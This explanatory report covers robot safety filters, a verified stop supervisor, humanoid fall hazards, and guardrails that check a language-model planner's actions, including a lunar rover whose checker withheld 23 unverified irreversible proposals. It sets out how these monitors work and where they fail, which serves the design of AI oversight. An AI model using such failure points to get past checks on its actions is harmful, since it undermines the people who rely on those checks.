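If the planner commands full forward speed when the robot is 1 metre from the wall, the filter replaces that command with braking at 1.1 metres per second squared, regardless of why the planner issued it.

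The filter still depends on the measured distance to the wall. If the robot measures every distance as 20 centimetres too long, it stops as little as 10 centimetres from the wall instead of 30. If the error exceeds 30 centimetres, the robot can hit the wall even though the calculated $h$ stays positive. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from each measured distance. If measurements are between 20 centimetres too short and 20 too long, the robot then stops between 30 and 70 centimetres away. Conformal prediction can supply the 20-centimetre bound, but if that bound holds in 95% of runs, the calculation guarantees the minimum distance only in those runs.

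The braking figure matters in the same way. On a wet floor where the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 50 centimetres to stop instead of 25. If it begins full braking 55 centimetres from the wall, it stops 5 centimetres away.

### A verified supervisor for nuclear inspection

Engineers can sometimes prove that the program of a supervisor or filter is correct, because it can be far simpler than a planner. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) did this for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate supervisor has a single rule, which is to stop the robot if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

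Model checking, which explores every possible way a program can run, proved that whenever the supervisor registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers the robot as stopped. A second proof shows that after a stop request, the program that passes speed commands to the wheels replaces every command with zero.

They then sent the robot to three inspection points, in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into its path, and the robot stopped every time. In the simulation, the supervisor stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to plan wider paths.

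The proof sets no time limit for "eventually". Five centimetres is also too little for a robot that travels at half a metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, which needs 6.25 centimetres to stop even if it reacts instantly. The proof concerns what the supervisor believes, so it remains valid if the lidar misses a glass door and the supervisor never comes to believe that something is too close.

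In the prototype, the supervisor and the navigation software use the same lidar and the same computer, so one fault can disable both. Benjumea and colleagues say the project aims to separate the two completely, with different processors and duplicate sensors.

### When stopping is not safe

Benjumea and colleagues also acknowledge that stopping doesn't guarantee a safe state, especially if the robot stops near a hazard. They consider their rule only part of a safety argument, which would also have to cover which states are safe and how the robot recovers. For example, an arm that has trapped someone's hand should release it, because holding still would keep up the pressure.

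In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop with the pan still in its hand. They propose that the robot keep a metre away from the child instead of the usual 30 centimetres, slow down and put the pan somewhere further away.

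Humanoids make the problem harder because many of them can't stand without power. When the power is cut, brakes hold a factory arm in place, but a humanoid may fall over. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall pivoted at its feet and fell, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. If it weighed 60 kilograms, the fall would release about 500 joules, more than a thousand times the energy that the force limit allowed in the earlier example. The robot could hit anyone within 1.7 metres of its feet.

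The robot could crouch or sit down before the power goes off, but its balance software, sensors and leg motors would have to keep working for a few more seconds. These parts would then belong to the safety function and have to meet its required failure rate, which is much harder than making a switch reliable. A fault in the balance software could also cause a fall.

No published ISO standard yet addresses this hazard for industrial robots. When BSI proposed a new standard, it explained that ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of mobility and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers legged and wheeled robots that ISO says "could become unstable in the absence of power". By June 2026, the committee was reviewing a draft. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for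 Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

The planned standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid that performs for a crowd or works in someone's kitchen. ISO refers to another standard, ISO 13482, for mobile robots outside industry.

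### Checking the facts before an irreversible action

Separation rules and barrier functions constrain a robot's motion. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole steps of a plan. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, plans for a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a Moon base. A separate program decides which of the planned steps the rover may carry out.

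That program applies a stricter rule to actions the rover can't undo. Looking for a spare part on the wrong shelf wastes only a little time, so the rover may search a shelf unless a measurement has already ruled it out. Removing a module from a powered unit permanently damages the connector, so the rover may remove a module only after it has verified every precondition, including approval from Earth.

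The program records each fact as true, false or undecided, and only measurements can change these entries. Even if the planner's output and the inventory both list a stand as empty, the entry stays undecided until a sensor checks the stand. If an irreversible action depends on an undecided fact, the program finds the quickest set of measurements that will decide it before any deadline.

From this, Huang and colleagues prove that the rover never carries out an irreversible action whose preconditions are false. The result holds for any planner, however faulty, even if every inventory record is wrong. It assumes that conclusive measurements are correct, that actions change only what their descriptions list, and that nothing changes between the last check and the action. In the proof, the entries are correct at the start and each measurement adds only correct ones, so a precondition recorded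 as true is true.

The researchers tested this in a simplified simulation. They counted an action as hazardous if the rover couldn't undo it and one of its preconditions was false. They also varied how often the observations were wrong:

| Wrong observations | Trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21,000 |
| 0.1% to 2% | 0 of 5,000 |
| 5% | 2 of 1,000 |
| 10% | 4 of 1,000 |

The 21,000 trials included some in which every plan with an irreversible action had a deliberate fault and others in which every inventory entry was false. A rover that acted unless it knew a precondition was false took a hazardous action in about 7% of the same trials.

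Hazardous actions stayed rare even when many observations were wrong, because an error can lead to one only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true. In a more detailed physical simulation of the rover, 40 of 5,537 sensed values (0.72%) were wrong, which is within the range of error rates at which no hazardous action occurred.

This result supports the design, but it doesn't establish a failure rate as low as those for industrial safety functions. There were 1,000 trials at each error rate, and no failures in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.3% per mission. The errors in the trials were also independent, whereas a shadow across a label could spoil every reading of it. Some sensors were much less accurate than average. The check of whether the gripper was holding anything was wrong in 3 of 64 cases.

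In 58 runs of the detailed simulation, the language model proposed 19 irreversible actions before the rover had verified their preconditions. The researchers inserted four more such proposals, and the program withheld all 23. In 36 runs under the more permissive rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of those eight, it placed cargo on an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground.

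The extra checks added little time. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run of the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when the rover had to verify the preconditions of every action, including those it could undo.

The guarantee depends on which actions people classify as irreversible and which preconditions they list. Five of the 58 runs failed because an item came to rest off its support, where the rover couldn't pick it up. The rover couldn't reverse that outcome, but the study doesn't count it as hazardous because the researchers had classified picking and placing as reversible. In the kitchen, running the microwave could have the precondition "the bowl is not metal". The program would then block a confident but unverified choice of the metal bowl, unless the camera misread the metal as plastic.

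### Do robots run by foundation models need separate guardrails?

Kim and colleagues propose a separate guardrail for robots that use foundation models, which are large networks, such as language models or vision-language-action models (VLAs), that people adapt to many tasks. Every plan and command has to pass through the guardrail before it reaches the motors. A decision gate examines the plan and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate, such as a barrier-function filter, then checks each movement.

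The proposed design uses two gates, a collision filter and a language model. The filter doesn't detect that a plan to hand someone a knife may be dangerous. The language model can detect this, but takes too long to prevent a collision, so the design needs both. The guardrail should also share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, so that engineers can test and update it separately.

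The main alternative is to train safe behaviour into the model itself. Kim and colleagues mention Google's Gemini Robotics, which has rules such as not placing a soft toy on a hot stove. They accept that training improves typical behaviour, but object that when it fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops the model's mistake from reaching the motors. Training data also contains few catastrophic failures, so the model has little chance to learn about them.

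Ten of the paper's twelve authors work at universities, one at Amazon and one at NVIDIA. The paper relies on arguments and worked examples, not experiments. Its strongest support comes from systems like the lunar rover, where a separate program blocked unverified proposals that the planner made during normal work. These systems are good evidence that an outside check helps, but they don't prove that no future model could be safe without one.

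Guardrails depend on perception too. A separation monitor has to detect the person, and the rover's program needs correct measurements. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that two foundation models from different companies may have learned from the same data and so make the same mistakes. A guardrail with its own sensor and simple rules avoids some of these shared mistakes, but a second language model looking at the same image may avoid very few.

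Guardrails can also make a robot less useful, as they did for the arm that completed 41 laps. Kim and colleagues warn that this loss adds up if every layer applies its strictest rule. The decision gate may reject any plan that brings the robot near a person, even when the action gate could keep it at a safe distance. They suggest that the decision gate reject such a plan only when the action gate can't keep that distance. This would keep the robot working, but the gates would no longer be fully independent.

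The most serious objection to these layers is that they miss harms that depend on context. A robot that hands a patient the wrong medicine can move slowly, press gently and keep the correct distance from everyone in the room, so no force limit or collision filter would react. Tests of CORE, the system that looks for wet-floor signs and rows of cones, measured part of this gap. With a filter that only avoided obstacles, the robot entered the forbidden area in every unsafe task, in simulation and on the real Spot robot. When Ravichandran and colleagues had a language model write the safety rules before the robot saw the building, the robot handled 16.6% of the unsafe tasks correctly in simulation, compared with 93.3% with CORE.

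The barrier-function filter enforced every rule that the software had placed correctly on the map, and it caused none of CORE's failures. With a reliable filter, safety therefore depends on whether the forbidden area is defined correctly.

The rover's approach suits the medicine better than a motion filter does. The robot could treat handing over a drug as irreversible and first verify the label, the dose and the patient's identity. The rover similarly had to read the serial plate on its cargo before delivery, and those readings were wrong 0.57% of the time. A hospital would need a much lower error rate, and the check would still miss an allergy that nobody had listed as a precondition.

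### What human supervision can add

People can supervise a robot before it acts, while it moves or after it stops. How much they can prevent depends largely on how much time they have. If a robot is travelling at 1 metre per second and the person watching it takes a second to press the emergency stop, the robot covers a metre before it begins to brake, so the person can't replace an automatic separation monitor.

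Industrial safety rules take into account that people may react slowly or panic. When a worker programs an arm by hand, they hold a three-position enabling switch, and the arm can move only while the switch is in the middle position. The arm stops if they let go or squeeze hard in fright. After a protective stop, a restart interlock can keep the robot still until someone resets the interlock, which gives that person a chance to check that nobody is inside the cell.

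Requiring approval before an action works best when the action can wait. A request from the Moon to Earth takes about five minutes, mostly because a flight controller has to review it. In 28,000 trials of a repair that required approval, the rover never removed the module before an answer arrived. Under the permissive rule, it removed the module early in all but one of 28,000 trials, and the flight controller would have refused in about half of them.

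The proof ensures that the rover waits for an answer, but the answer can be wrong. For example, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. A person who approves hundreds of routine requests may also stop reading them carefully, so a robot that asks less often can make each approval more useful.

A supervised robot also needs a plan for when nobody can respond. In one lunar run, the planner proposed asking for approval at 723 seconds, but the rover had to send the request by 616 seconds to get a reply before Earth set. The rover left the module in place and ended the mission without completing the repair.
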